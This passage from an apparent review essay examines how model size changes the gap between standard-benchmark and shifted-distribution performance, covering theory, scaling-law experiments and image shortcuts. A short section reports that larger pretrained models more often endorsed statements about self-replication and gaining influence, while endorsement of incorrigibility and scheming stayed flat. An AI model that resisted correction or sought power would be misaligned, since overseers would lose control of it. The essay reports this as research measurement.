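Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024) get a more pessimistic result from a similar network in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Their shift adds a random displacement to each input, independent of the input and comparable to it in size. The network again fits its noisy training labels exactly. This does almost no harm on unshifted inputs, because the network stores the noise in very many minor directions that each barely matter for a new input. The displacement adds variation in those directions, so the stored noise affects the predictions much more.

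As training data accumulate, the excess error on unshifted inputs goes to zero. The excess error on shifted inputs stays above a constant multiple of

(noise variance) × (strength of the shift) × (p/h + s)

where p is the number of input dimensions, h is the number of hidden units, and s is the share of the inputs' variance that lies in minor directions. Widening the network shrinks p/h but leaves s alone. In one of the paper's own examples s approaches 1, so going from h = p to unlimited width only halves this lower bound. The relative gap meanwhile grows without limit as data accumulate.

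The theorem requires the number of dimensions, p, to be at least the fourth power of the number of training examples, which means 100 million dimensions for 100 examples. The paper's simulations used 40 dimensions and 40 training examples, and the shifted error still fell as the network widened. A shift does much less harm if it leaves the minor directions unchanged. According to *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024), if a few major directions still dominate the shifted inputs, the error of overparameterized ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) falls as fast with more data as it would without a shift.

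### Shifts in the task itself

Language models can also learn from solved examples in a prompt, without any change to their parameters (in-context learning). In *Bigger Is Safer*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) ask how large a change of task such a learner can handle. Their learner is a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism that language models use to combine the parts of a prompt. Each task is a linear regression with d coefficients, and the prompt contains N solved examples. Size here is m, the dimension of each attention head (one of the parallel units in the layer).

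The distribution of tasks may move by any Wasserstein distance up to ρ. This distance measures how far one would have to carry the probability to turn one distribution into the other. The error under the worst such move is at most

error without the shift + C ρ √(d/m) + ρ²/(2√N) + a term of order 1/N

where C does not depend on ρ, m or N. Keeping the second term below a fixed allowance lets ρ grow as √m, so a learner with heads four times as large tolerates twice the shift. But the third term does not contain m. If the error may rise by ε, the bound never permits a shift larger than √(2ε√N), however large the heads. With 16 examples and ε = 0.1, that is about 0.9.

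The factor √(d/m) is close to an assumption, because m enters the proof through the assumption that the loss becomes less sensitive to the task as heads get larger. After full training, the learner makes the same predictions as ridge regression on the examples in the prompt, and the formula for ridge regression does not contain m.

On synthetic tasks, with head dimensions from 4 to 1,024, the tolerated shift grew roughly as m to the power 0.45, close to the predicted 0.5. Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 real language models on prompts in which some examples had the wrong label, and measured the largest share of wrong labels that left accuracy above 70%. In the Qwen2.5 family, with eight examples, this share rose from 44% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 59% for the 3-billion-parameter model. I read this as weak support for the theory, since a model that learned its rule from the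 examples would get the task backwards once most labels were wrong.

 The larger model probably relied in part on what it already knew about the subject.

### Features that work only in the training mix

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studies features that predict the answer in training and then stop doing so, which the random-feature model lacks. In one of the paper's image collections, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. The background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label for most training images but fails for a waterbird on land.

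They trained models of increasing size and gave extra weight to the rare combinations of bird and background, so that every combination counted equally in training. They then measured the worst-group error, which is the error on the combination the model handles worst. They did the same with celebrity portraits, where the task is to recognise blond hair and few of the men are blond.

On the portraits, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Widening it up to 96-fold lowered its average error but raised its worst-group error above 60%. On the birds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a model with 90 random features, while models large enough to fit all the training data had 42.4% at best. Larger models therefore do better than small ones on a test with the training mix but worse on a test made up of the rare combinations, and both the absolute and the relative gap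 between the tests grow with size.

A large model can fit every training example whichever feature it relies on, because it can memorise the exceptions using details peculiar to single images. Training tends to find the solution with the smallest weights among those that fit every example, and memorising each exception makes the weights larger. The model therefore relies on the feature that leaves the fewest exceptions.

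Suppose 300 of 3,000 training examples are in the minority groups. The spurious feature has no noise, while the genuine one points to the wrong answer 16% of the time, as in the paper's linear model when the noise is as large as the signal. Relying on the spurious feature leaves the model 300 examples to memorise, and relying on the genuine one leaves about 480, so the model uses the spurious feature. If the groups were equally large, the spurious feature would leave 1,500 examples to memorise, and the model would use the genuine one.

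A small model can't memorise, so its mistakes on the heavily weighted minority push it towards the genuine feature. Extra weight doesn't do this for a large linear model, because once the model can fit every example, weighted and unweighted training converge to the same solution. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for suitable noise levels, a sufficiently large model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, while one with no capacity to memorise can stay below a quarter. The theorem applies only when at most one training example in 2,001 comes from the minority. But in simulations with a 10% minority, the worst-group error still rose from 28.5% to about 55% as the model grew. When the groups were balanced, the large models did better than all the small ones.

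Without reweighting, small models also did badly on the worst group, so these findings do not show that larger models are worse under ordinary training. They show that reweighting works for small models but not for large ones. Another remedy does work for large models. When the researchers balanced the groups by discarding all but 3.4% of the portraits, a large network reached a worst-group error of 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as that of the small network trained on all the portraits.

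Training also gives the random-feature network the smallest weights that fit its data, so the opposite results come from the data and not from the training method. A model that scores well on a standard test may still rely on spurious features. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that such reliance can lower the error on the training distribution.

### Known points on a line of tasks

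In Gans's coverage model, which has no noise or spurious features, tasks lie along a line. The AI system has the right answers at randomly scattered points, with an average of λ_G per unit of length, and interpolates between them. (The subscript distinguishes λ_G from the joint error λ.) The right answer follows a Brownian motion, a random path on which the difference between the answers to two tasks has a variance equal to the distance between the tasks.

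For a task at distance u from the left end of a gap of length X between two neighbouring known points, the expected squared error is u(X − u)/X. This error is zero at both ends of the gap and X/4 in the middle, and it averages X/6 over the gap.

A task drawn uniformly from the line lands in a gap with probability proportional to the gap's length, X. The average length of the gap around such a task is therefore the mean of X² divided by the mean of X. For randomly scattered points, that is (2/λ_G²)/(1/λ_G) = 2/λ_G, so the mean error is 1/(3λ_G). This is twice the mean error when every gap counts equally, which is 1/(6λ_G) because the average gap is 1/λ_G long.

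Doubling the density halves both errors. The absolute gap between them, 1/(6λ_G), goes to zero as the density grows, but the relative gap is always 2.

The bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres works the same way. The engineer's average is 5 metres and the pedestrian's is 6.8, a ratio of 1.36. Adding a pylon in the middle of every span gives spans of 1 and 4 metres and averages of 2.5 and 3.4, so the ratio is still 1.36. If builders instead used the same number of new pylons to divide each long span into three, the averages would be 2.5 and about 2.53, and the ratio would fall to about 1.01. In general the ratio is 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. It stays constant only if growth adds knowledge regardless of where the gaps are.

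Reading the first average as a benchmark score is problematic because an examiner who takes one task from each gap has to know where the gaps are and pick new tasks for every new model. If the examiner instead writes a fixed list of tasks without knowing where the gaps are, each task on the list has an expected error of 1/(3λ_G), the same as each task in use. The expected difference between the two tests is then zero.

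A gap between two fixed tests lasts only if the density varies along the line, an extension that Gans mentions. Suppose the density is 10 in a well-documented region and 1 in an obscure one. The expected errors are then about 1/30 and 1/3. A test with 90% of its tasks from the first region has an error of 0.063, while actual use split equally between the regions has an error of 0.183, or 2.9 times as much. Multiplying both densities by the same factor leaves this ratio unchanged.

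### Ever rarer patterns

In the coverage model, growth improves every region in proportion. Another family of models assumes that a system masters common things first and rarer ones as it grows. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) cites early versions by Hutter (2021) and by Michaud and colleagues (2023). *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) covers parameters, data and training steps in a single framework.

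These mathematical models treat a task as an endless list of separate patterns, ranked by frequency. By Zipf's law, the pattern of rank k occurs in proportion to k^(−a), with a greater than 1. A trained model learns patterns in order of frequency up to some rank K, and almost nothing beyond it. The loss that further training could remove is the combined frequency of the unlearned patterns, which is proportional to K^(−(a−1)).

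The frontier moves at a different rate with each kind of scale, and the scarcest resource determines how far it gets. Zou and colleagues assume that K grows at most in proportion to the number of parameters. With D training examples, K grows as D^(1/a), because it takes more examples for rarer patterns to appear.

The paper covers only one test distribution, but a second is easy to add. Suppose the benchmark has the same frequencies as the training data, while the frequencies in use fall off more slowly, as k^(−b) with b less than a. The error in use is then proportional to K^(−(b−1)), and the relative gap grows as K^(a−b).

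With a = 2 and b = 1.5, a model whose frontier is at rank 100 fails on about 0.6% of the benchmark and 7.6% of use, a ratio of about 13. With the frontier at rank 10,000, it fails on 0.006% and 0.77%, a ratio of about 126. The absolute gap falls from 7 percentage points to less than 1, while the ratio grows tenfold. Moving the frontier this far takes at least 100 times as many parameters and about 10,000 times as much data.

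The result is different for other tails. If the frequencies in use fall off at the same rate as in training, the relative gap settles at a constant. If use involves only a finite number of patterns, the error in use reaches zero once the frontier has passed them all. Rankings are more stable. Among models trained on the same mix, the one with the most distant frontier has learned every pattern the others have, so it ranks first on every test. Models trained on different mixes learn patterns in different orders, so their ranking can change from one test to another.

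The absolute gap can also persist if the training data lack the rarest patterns. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) analyses a similar model in which the training data contain no patterns beyond rank k. This leaves an error of order k^(−(a−1)) that more data of the same kind cannot remove.

The long-tail account is weakest where it assumes that patterns are separate. Someone who has learned to add common numbers can usually add rare ones too, and a network that generalises in this way would learn many rare patterns long before its frontier reached them. The experiments in *Effective Frontiers* use an artificial task with 1,000 tokens, built to have separate patterns, so they confirm the algebra but can't show whether real skills are separate too.

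### Observations that would separate the models

| Model | What growth does | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | Reduces the error from fitting noise | Falls to a floor set by the data | Can rise or fall |
| Spurious features | Makes it possible to memorise exceptions | Grows | Grows |
| Coverage | Adds known points everywhere in proportion | Goes to zero | Constant |
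| Long tail | Adds the next most frequent patterns | Goes to zero | Grows if use has a heavier tail |

If scaling up one kind of model cuts its error on a standard test tenfold, the coverage model predicts that its error on a harder test also falls tenfold. The long-tail model with the exponents above predicts that the error on the harder test falls only by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. If the harder test consists of exceptions to a spurious feature, the error on it should rise.

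The random-feature model predicts that plotting shifted error against unshifted error for networks of different widths gives a straight line, which should stop before either error reaches zero. In the worked example, widening the network from two hidden units per training example reduces the unshifted error by less than a factor of four, however wide it gets. If more data moved the end of the line closer to zero, that would be further evidence for this model.

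Sorting a model's mistakes by how often each skill occurs in its training data would help distinguish the coverage explanation from the long-tail one. If the long-tail explanation is right, a fairly sharp frequency threshold should separate the skills the model has from those it lacks, and that threshold should move towards rarer skills as the model grows. If the coverage explanation is right, common and rare skills should improve together. Researchers can test for spurious features by balancing the groups in the training data and checking whether the worst-group error of large models falls.

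All these comparisons require subtracting each test's unavoidable error. If 2% of the standard test's answer key is wrong, a model's measured error levels off near 2% while its error on the harder test keeps falling. The relative gap then appears to shrink even if the true one is constant.

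## Experiments that train the same kind of model at many sizes

Researchers can measure how model size affects the gap between scores on two tests by training models that differ in size and little else, then giving them all the same tests. If the gap differs between smaller and larger models, size caused the difference, because the models share an architecture, a source of text and a training method. The result may not hold with a different architecture, source or method.

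Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 language models, 85 on each of three collections of text. CommonPile contains openly licensed and public-domain text, including a lot of academic and legal writing. DCLM Baseline is filtered web text, and Nemotron-CC mixes web text with machine-written rephrasings. Training compute ranged from 10^18 to 10^20 floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are individual additions and multiplications. At each compute budget, the researchers tried different splits between model size and amount of text. Their main trends follow the best model at each budget, so parameters and data grow together.

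### A law for the ratio of two losses

Held and colleagues mostly measure loss instead of accuracy. They express loss in bits per byte, which is the number of bits needed to encode each byte of a text, or of a correct answer, using the model's predictions. A lower value means better predictions.

Loss usually falls as a power of compute F, so that E(F) = αF^(−β), where α sets the starting level and β the rate of improvement. Suppose this holds for a baseline test b and a comparison test c, each with its own α and β. Dividing one law by the other gives

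E_c(F) / E_b(F) = (α_c/α_b) · F^(β_b − β_c) = γF^Δβ

The constant γ reflects the initial disparity, and Δβ is the baseline's rate of improvement minus the comparison test's. If Δβ is negative, the comparison test improves faster and the ratio falls. If Δβ is positive, the ratio rises, even if both losses are falling. If Δβ is zero, the ratio stays constant, as in Gans's coverage model. The long-tail account predicts a positive Δβ for a test with a heavier tail than the baseline.

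This is a relative gap between losses, not between error rates. Held and colleagues prefer a ratio because a small absolute difference in loss can mean a large difference in what a big model can do.

### Academic subjects

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, which the researchers sorted into four groups. They used science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) as the baseline. The table shows how far the other groups were behind STEM at the smallest and largest compute budgets.

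| Training text | Humanities | Social sciences | Miscellaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPile | 29% → within 5% | 16% → within 5% | 19% → within 5% |
| DCLM Baseline | 21% → 12% | 8% → 2% | 4% → parity |
| Nemotron-CC | 21% → 4% | 9% → parity | 8% → parity |

All nine gaps narrowed. The humanities gap on DCLM narrowed most slowly, and Held and colleagues point out that web scrapes contain little sound legal or philosophical writing. If that trend continued, the humanities gap would close at very roughly 10^23 FLOPs, a thousand times the largest compute budget tested.

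For Nemotron-CC, the paper also gives the losses. STEM loss fell from 2.45 to 1.56 bits per byte and humanities loss from 3.16 to 1.61, so the gap shrank from 0.71 to 0.05 and the ratio of humanities to STEM loss from 1.29 to 1.03. (The 21% in the table doesn't quite match these losses, which give a starting gap of 29% of the STEM loss, or 22% of the humanities loss.) The exponents β are about 0.098 for STEM and 0.146 for humanities, so Δβ is about −0.048 and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the ratio by about 0.89.

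Taken literally, the same law predicts that humanities will overtake STEM at about 2 × 10^20 FLOPs and reach a loss 17% below it by 10^22. That seems unlikely, but a power law with a nonzero Δβ cannot level off at parity. The subjects therefore converge over the range of compute tested, but the law gives no reason to expect them to stay level beyond it. Each group is also an average over many subjects, so a gap between two subjects in the same group could grow without showing up in these figures.

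### Varieties of English

The results for regional English are less encouraging. Held and colleagues used the written part of the International Corpus of English, which samples texts from educated speakers in each country according to a common plan. Loss fell on every variety as compute grew. Relative to US English, though, the varieties moved in different directions:

| Variety | Change relative to US English per tenfold compute |
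|---|---|
| Canada | Gains 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points |
| Singapore | Gains 0 to 0.1 points |
| Nigeria | Loses 0.3 to 0.8 points |
| Sri Lanka | Loses 0.5 to 0.9 points |

The ranges cover the three training collections. These effects are small compared with those on MMLU. Nigerian English fell at most 1.6 percentage points further behind US English over the whole hundredfold range of compute. The absolute gap can also shrink while the ratio grows. For instance, if Nigerian English went from 3.4% to 5% behind while the loss on US English fell by more than about a third, the difference in bits per byte would still have shrunk.

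Some varieties of English changed places. On DCLM, Canadian English started further behind US English than Sri Lankan English did, but overtook Sri Lankan English at about 3 × 10^19 FLOPs. On CommonPile, Singapore started behind Nigeria and overtook it at 6 × 10^19. The paper also reports that Singapore and Nigeria started within one point of each other and were about three points apart at 10^20 FLOPs, with Singapore 2% behind US English and Nigeria 5%. With straight trend lines, two varieties that start a point apart and cross at 6 × 10^19 would be only an eighth of a point apart at 10^20, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

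Because of the crossings, the varieties of English can rank differently from one model to the next, so a developer who looks only at the current model could be wrong about which users the next one will serve worst. The models from one training collection would still rank in the same order whichever variety the test used, because loss falls with compute on every variety.

Across the ten varieties in the analysis, the slopes correlate strongly with the estimated number of English speakers online in each country when linguists collected the corpus (R between 0.82 and 0.84). A country with ten times as many speakers has a slope 0.3 to 0.4 points better. The starting levels don't clearly correlate with speaker numbers. This fits a hypothesis by Rolf and colleagues (2021) that a group's share of the training data mainly affects how fast the model improves on that group. However, ten countries is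 a small sample, and people in countries with many English speakers online may also write in a style closer to American English.

Unavoidable loss is another possible explanation for a widening ratio, because some collections of text are inherently harder to predict than others. As an invented example, suppose the unavoidable loss is 0.60 on US texts and 0.70 on Nigerian texts, and a small model has another 0.60 of avoidable loss on both. The ratio of Nigerian to US loss is 1.30/1.20, or about 1.08. If a larger model halves the avoidable loss on both, the ratio becomes 1.00/0.90, or about 1.11. The gap appears to widen, although the model improved by the same amount on both. It isn't obvious why unpredictability would vary with the number of internet users, so the correlation counts against this being the full explanation. But the fitted law has no term for unavoidable loss, so it can't be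 used to separate the two explanations.

Held and colleagues also varied parameters and data separately. When they increased the number of parameters and held the amount of text fixed, the gaps changed much as they had in the main experiment. (The paper gives the fixed amount as 10 billion tokens, or word fragments, in one place and about 500 million in another.) When they trained a 40-million-parameter model on more and more text, it improved on all varieties of English together, and the gaps between US English and the others hardly changed.

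They conclude that model size drives the shifts. That is right for the models they tested, but 40 million parameters is very small. Consistent with the long-tail account, a model that small may have had no room for the rarer features of any variety, however much text it was trained on. More data might well shift the gaps of a model with billions of parameters.

### Statements about risk

The third case study uses questions that have no right answers. Anthropic researchers had earlier used a language model to write 154 sets of questions about worrying tendencies, such as whether a system would object to being shut down. Held and colleagues grouped sets from this collection into five clusters and measured the average probability that each model gave to the risky answer.

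With more compute, models became more likely to endorse statements about self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication. Endorsement of scheming and incorrigibility (resistance to correction) stayed flat or fell. The steepest fall was 0.39 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, for incorrigibility on Nemotron-CC. An overall risk score could therefore rise or fall with size, depending on how many questions the examiner took from each cluster.

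All the probabilities stayed within a few points of 50%, so even the largest model was close to chance. I wouldn't conclude much from this about how a finished chatbot behaves.

### From loss to accuracy

Benchmarks usually report accuracy, and a gap in accuracy can behave quite differently from a gap in loss. Held and colleagues found that accuracy on multiple-choice tests follows an S-shaped curve as loss falls. It stays near the guessing rate, climbs steeply and then flattens out near 100%.

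Suppose the loss on test B is always 10% higher than on test A, so that Δβ is zero. Suppose also that accuracy on both tests is 25% + 75%/(1 + exp((loss − 1.2)/0.15)), a curve invented for illustration. Then:

| Loss on A | Loss on B | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Absolute gap | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 2.20 | 25.4% | 25.1% | 0.3 points | 1.00 |
| 1.20 | 1.32 | 62.5% | 48.3% | 14.2 points | 1.38 |
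| 0.60 | 0.66 | 98.7% | 98.0% | 0.6 points | 1.48 |

The ratio of losses stays constant, the ratio of error rates keeps rising, and the absolute gap in accuracy grows and then shrinks. A study would therefore find that scaling widens the accuracy gap if it covered only the first two rows, or nearly removes it if it covered only the last two.

The results also depend on how the questions are posed and scored. When models had to choose a letter from A to D, compute explained only 28% of the variation in MMLU loss, and the highest accuracy was 82.0%. When the prompt left out the options and the researchers scored the text of each answer, compute explained 68% of the variation, but the highest accuracy fell to 57.7%. The researchers settled on showing the options and scoring the letter and text together. With that format, compute explained 61% of the variation, and the highest accuracy was 81.3%.

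Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that accuracy rises steadily with scale on some individual tasks but levels off or falls on others. They argue that no simple family of curves fits them all. They trained a neural network on the records of existing models, and it predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves.

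In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) reused the 85 DCLM models and found some tasks on which loss didn't fall with compute. They tested the models on predicting people's answers to the World Values Survey, their choices in psychology experiments, and their later answers in a study that followed Americans from 1986 to 2019. Loss fell with compute on all three, and compute explained between 85% and 97% of the variation, but on one of the psychology experiments the slope was zero. If loss falls as a power law on one test and doesn't fall at all on another, the ratio between the two losses grows without limit.

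Ziems and colleagues tested whether larger models would do better on the tasks where scaling had not helped if they were trained on them directly. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on their tasks. On those where scaling had not helped, the larger fine-tuned models still did not do noticeably better than the smaller ones. These tasks included matching human risk aversion and matching how people apply what they learn about rewards in one task to a related one.

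### Why size helps with rare tasks

The English results suggest that larger models can fall further behind on less common material. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) find in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that larger models learn rare tasks that smaller ones never learn. Both can be true because the effect of extra size depends on where the model starts.

Huang and colleagues begin with a standard scaling law, in which loss is a constant plus A/N^α plus B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. More data shrinks only the last term, so training a small model for longer doesn't reduce A/N^α. Their value for α is 0.46, which means that ten times as many parameters cut that term to about a third.

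One analysis of which data a small model misses considers a network that learns several regression tasks with a limited number of shared internal features. Each feature accounts for some of the variation in one task, and its utility is that amount multiplied by how often the task occurs. The best network with room for N features provably keeps the N with the highest utility, so only larger networks learn the features of rare tasks and the minor features of complex tasks, which need many features.

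For example, take a common task that makes up 95% of the data and a rare one that makes up 5%. In both, let the features account for variation in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The first four features of the common task have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06. The first feature of the rare task has a utility of 0.05, just ahead of the common task's fifth at 0.04. If we measure error as a percentage of the error from always predicting the average, the theorem gives:

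| Features the network can hold | Error on common task | Error on rare task | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 100% | 61 points | 2.6 |
| 4 | 13% | 100% | 87 points | 7.4 |
| 5 | 13% | 39% | 26 points | 2.9 |
| No limit | Approaches 0 | Approaches 0 | Approaches 0 | Approaches 4.4 |

Growing the model from one feature to four helps only the common task, so both gaps widen. The fifth feature goes to the rare task, and both gaps shrink. As the model keeps growing, the absolute gap approaches zero and the relative gap approaches the square root of 95/5. The models in Held and colleagues' experiment may have been small enough that extra capacity still went mostly to features of the dominant varieties of English. If so, the gap for Nigerian English could narrow in larger models, but nobody has tested this.

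Huang and colleagues argue that whether a network learns something it hardly ever sees depends on interference between training steps, not just on capacity. Each step adjusts the parameters to suit the latest batch of examples. In a small network, steps for common tasks overwrite what the network learned from the last rare example. A larger network has already learned the common tasks well, so they produce only small adjustments, and what it learned from the rare example lasts until the next rare example appears.

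They tested this by withholding the rare task for a while and then presenting many examples at once, keeping its overall frequency the same. After each burst, the small networks learned some of the task and then lost nearly all of it, while the larger ones kept enough to build on.

The researchers then trained OLMo language models, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text with two invented tasks mixed in. They assigned each of 100 randomly chosen tokens a hidden number from 0 to 99. One task was to say whether the first of two tokens had the lower number, and the other was to add the two numbers, wrapping round at 100. These examples appeared at rates from roughly 1,000 per training batch to one every ten batches. The researchers kept half of the 10,000 possible pairs out of training to distinguish learning the rule from memorising the answers.

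Larger models learned tasks that appeared less often in training, and they also answered pairs they had not seen correctly. On the addition task, only larger models that saw the task fairly often went from memorising to generalising. Grouping the examples into less frequent bursts again raised the loss, even when the total number of examples stayed the same.

The researchers also measured interference directly, as the similarity between the adjustments that ordinary text produced and the direction that would improve the comparison task. In the 20-million-parameter model, the similarity averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average was almost exactly zero, so ordinary text hardly disturbed what the model had learned about the task.

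These experiments are good causal evidence because the researchers controlled both model size and task frequency. They don't show that size is the only remedy, however. The small networks in the regression experiments could represent each task individually, and Huang and colleagues suggest that showing a model more examples of a task may take fewer resources than making the model bigger. The researchers also tested only two very simple language-model tasks and mostly varied the width of the networks.

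### Shifted image tests

Making a model larger may not help if it has learned a shortcut. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained three sizes of a standard image network (ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, named for their number of layers). For each size, they tried several learning rates and penalties on large weights.

Larger networks did no better on Sagawa and colleagues' waterbird images, where the background usually indicates the answer. Size also had no effect on Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides whose test images come from a hospital not in the training data. On FMoW, satellite images from later years and different regions, going from 50 to 101 layers helped, but going from 101 to 152 did not. Sagawa and colleagues had found that larger models did worse on rare groups when training gave those groups extra weight, whereas Li and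 colleagues used ordinary training and mostly found no effect. But ResNet-152 has only about 2.3 times as many parameters as ResNet-50, while the OLMo experiment covered a thousandfold range.

Changing what the network learns to do made far more difference. An ordinary classifier predicts the label directly from the image. A generative classifier learns what images with each label look like and picks the label that makes the new image most probable, so it has to model the bird as well as the background.

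| Test | Ordinary classifier: standard / shifted accuracy | Generative classifier: standard / shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% / 32.2% | 96.8% / 79.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% / 78.3% | 98.3% / 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% / 27.5% | 62.8% / 35.8% |

For Waterbirds and FMoW, shifted accuracy means worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, the absolute gap fell from 56.6 points with the ordinary classifier to 17.4 with the generative one. The relative gap did not fall, because the in-distribution and shifted error rates dropped by similar factors. The shifted error rate was 6.1 times the in-distribution rate for the ordinary classifier and 6.4 times for the generative one. On the other two tests, this ratio rose slightly.

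The generative image model has 395 million parameters and ResNet-50 has 26 million, so size might explain the improvement. Li and colleagues therefore compared a generative classifier with an ordinary one of the same architecture and parameter count on CivilComments, a test of recognising toxic online comments. The ordinary classifier scored 91.4% on the standard test and 35.7% on its worst group, while the generative one scored 79.8% and 61.4%. Changing the training objective alone can therefore close much of the gap between standard and worst-group accuracy, though here it also lowered standard accuracy by 11.6 points.

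Larger generative classifiers improved on both the standard and the shifted versions of FMoW and CivilComments. On Camelyon17, a model 5.5 times as large did worse at the new hospital, which Li and colleagues attribute to overfitting on limited training data.

### Error floors on two mathematics benchmarks

A gap can also persist because scaling stops helping on one test before it stops helping on the other. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, looked for such limits in Pythia, a family of eight models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They used 128 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems. The models attempted each problem many times, and the researchers calculated the pass rate, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They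 fitted the law

−log(pass rate) = E₀ + C₀/C^a

where C is training compute, and E₀, C₀ and the exponent a are constants that depend on k. As compute grows, the last term goes to zero and E₀ remains. It is an error floor, and it implies that the pass rate can never exceed e^(−E₀).

With 10,000 attempts per problem, the fitted floor was zero on GSM8K and about 0.45 on MATH. Under this fit, unlimited compute would solve every GSM8K problem but only 64% of the MATH problems, leaving a permanent gap of 36 points. Later models have largely solved both benchmarks without thousands of attempts per problem. The floor on MATH was therefore specific to Pythia and its training, and is little evidence of how far language models in general can get.

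Even for Pythia, the floor depends on the fitting method. With a single attempt at each GSM8K problem, the law above gives a floor of about 2, which caps the pass rate at 14%. For the same models and problems, a second law that treats parameters and training tokens separately gives a floor of 3.87, which caps the pass rate at 2%.

Allowing more attempts at the same questions can also change both the size of the gap between the benchmarks and its trend with compute. The GSM8K floor disappears by about 100 attempts, while some of the MATH floor remains at 10,000. Yet at 10,000 attempts, the part of the error above the floor falls faster with compute on MATH, with an exponent of 0.58, compared with 0.38 on GSM8K.

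### Extending the trends to larger models

The largest training budget in Held and colleagues' study was 10^20 FLOPs. Pythia's largest model used about 200 times as much compute, and today's leading models use more than 100,000 times as much. It is unclear how far a trend found in small models extends to larger ones.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by leaving out Pythia's largest model and predicting its pass rate from models trained with less compute. Predictions based on compute alone became reliable only when some of those models were within a factor of about 30 to 100 of the target's compute. Predictions of overall loss can extrapolate further. Ziems and colleagues cite a later result in which Held predicted the loss of a 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.2% from runs at least 300 times smaller. But the gap between two tests is a difference between two trends, so a small error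 in either exponent can make the predicted gap very inaccurate over a long extrapolation.

As a rough extrapolation, if the gap between Nigerian and US English kept growing by 0.3 to 0.8 points per tenfold increase in compute, a further 100,000-fold increase would widen it from 5% to between 6.5% and 9%. That would still be a modest difference in loss, but because the curve relating loss to accuracy is S-shaped, it could correspond to a large difference in accuracy on some tasks and almost none on others.

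Companies also train their models further before releasing them, for example on instructions, human ratings and problems with checkable answers. Held and colleagues leave the effect of this post-training on gaps to future work, but it could be large. Ziems and colleagues chose models without post-training for their comparisons because post-training tends to narrow the range of opinions and behaviour that a model can imitate. Huang and colleagues note that it can also teach small models tasks they failed to learn from the original data. A developer could therefore widen or close a particular gap after the main training run without changing the number of parameters.

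## Experiments that separate model size from training data

Developers usually train larger models on more text or images, which often have to come from new sources. If a larger model then does better on an unusual test, the cause could be the extra parameters or the new data. To find out which, researchers have trained otherwise similar models and changed size and training data separately.

### One curve for each training collection

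In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of model size and training data in language models. They compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. They changed one thing at a time: the training text, the tokenizer (which splits text into word fragments), the architecture, the number of parameters, the length of text the model can process, or the settings of the training algorithm. For each checkpoint, they plotted the loss on one dataset against the loss on another.

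The formula for the resulting curves comes from Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*. For a model trained on a collection of text p, its losses L_x and L_y on two datasets x and y follow a shifted power law:

L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x|p)^κ + E_y|p

E_x|p is the lowest loss on x that this kind of model could reach with unlimited parameters and unlimited text from p, and E_y|p is the same limit for y. The bracket is therefore the avoidable loss on x, which a larger model or more of the same text could still remove. K determines how much avoidable loss on y goes with a given amount on x, and κ determines how the curve bends, with κ = 1 giving a straight line. (K and κ are unrelated to the quantities with those names in earlier sections.) The researchers estimate E_x|p and E_y|p from how each loss falls with parameters and data, then fit K and κ.

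Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the number of parameters moved checkpoints along the same curve, while changing the training text put them on a new one. They measured the area between the old and new curves over an interval 2 bits per byte wide. The area was 0.22 for a change of training text, 0.02 for a change of size, architecture or training settings, and 0.01 for a change of tokenizer. Dividing by the width gives an average distance between the curves of 0.11 bits per byte for training text and 0.01 for size. These averages are rough because the interval starts at a loss of zero, which no model reaches.

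Training text can have a very large effect on a single test. The table shows the losses (lower is better) of three 417-million-parameter Llama models after about 8 billion tokens of training. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages selected for educational content, C4 is a cleaned web crawl, and the Pile mixes many kinds of text. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation, and PIQA tests everyday physical knowledge.

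| Training text | Average over five general text collections | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.02 | 3.96 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 5.33 | 2.95 | 3.76 |
| The Pile | 3.41 | 4.46 | 3.26 | 4.18 |

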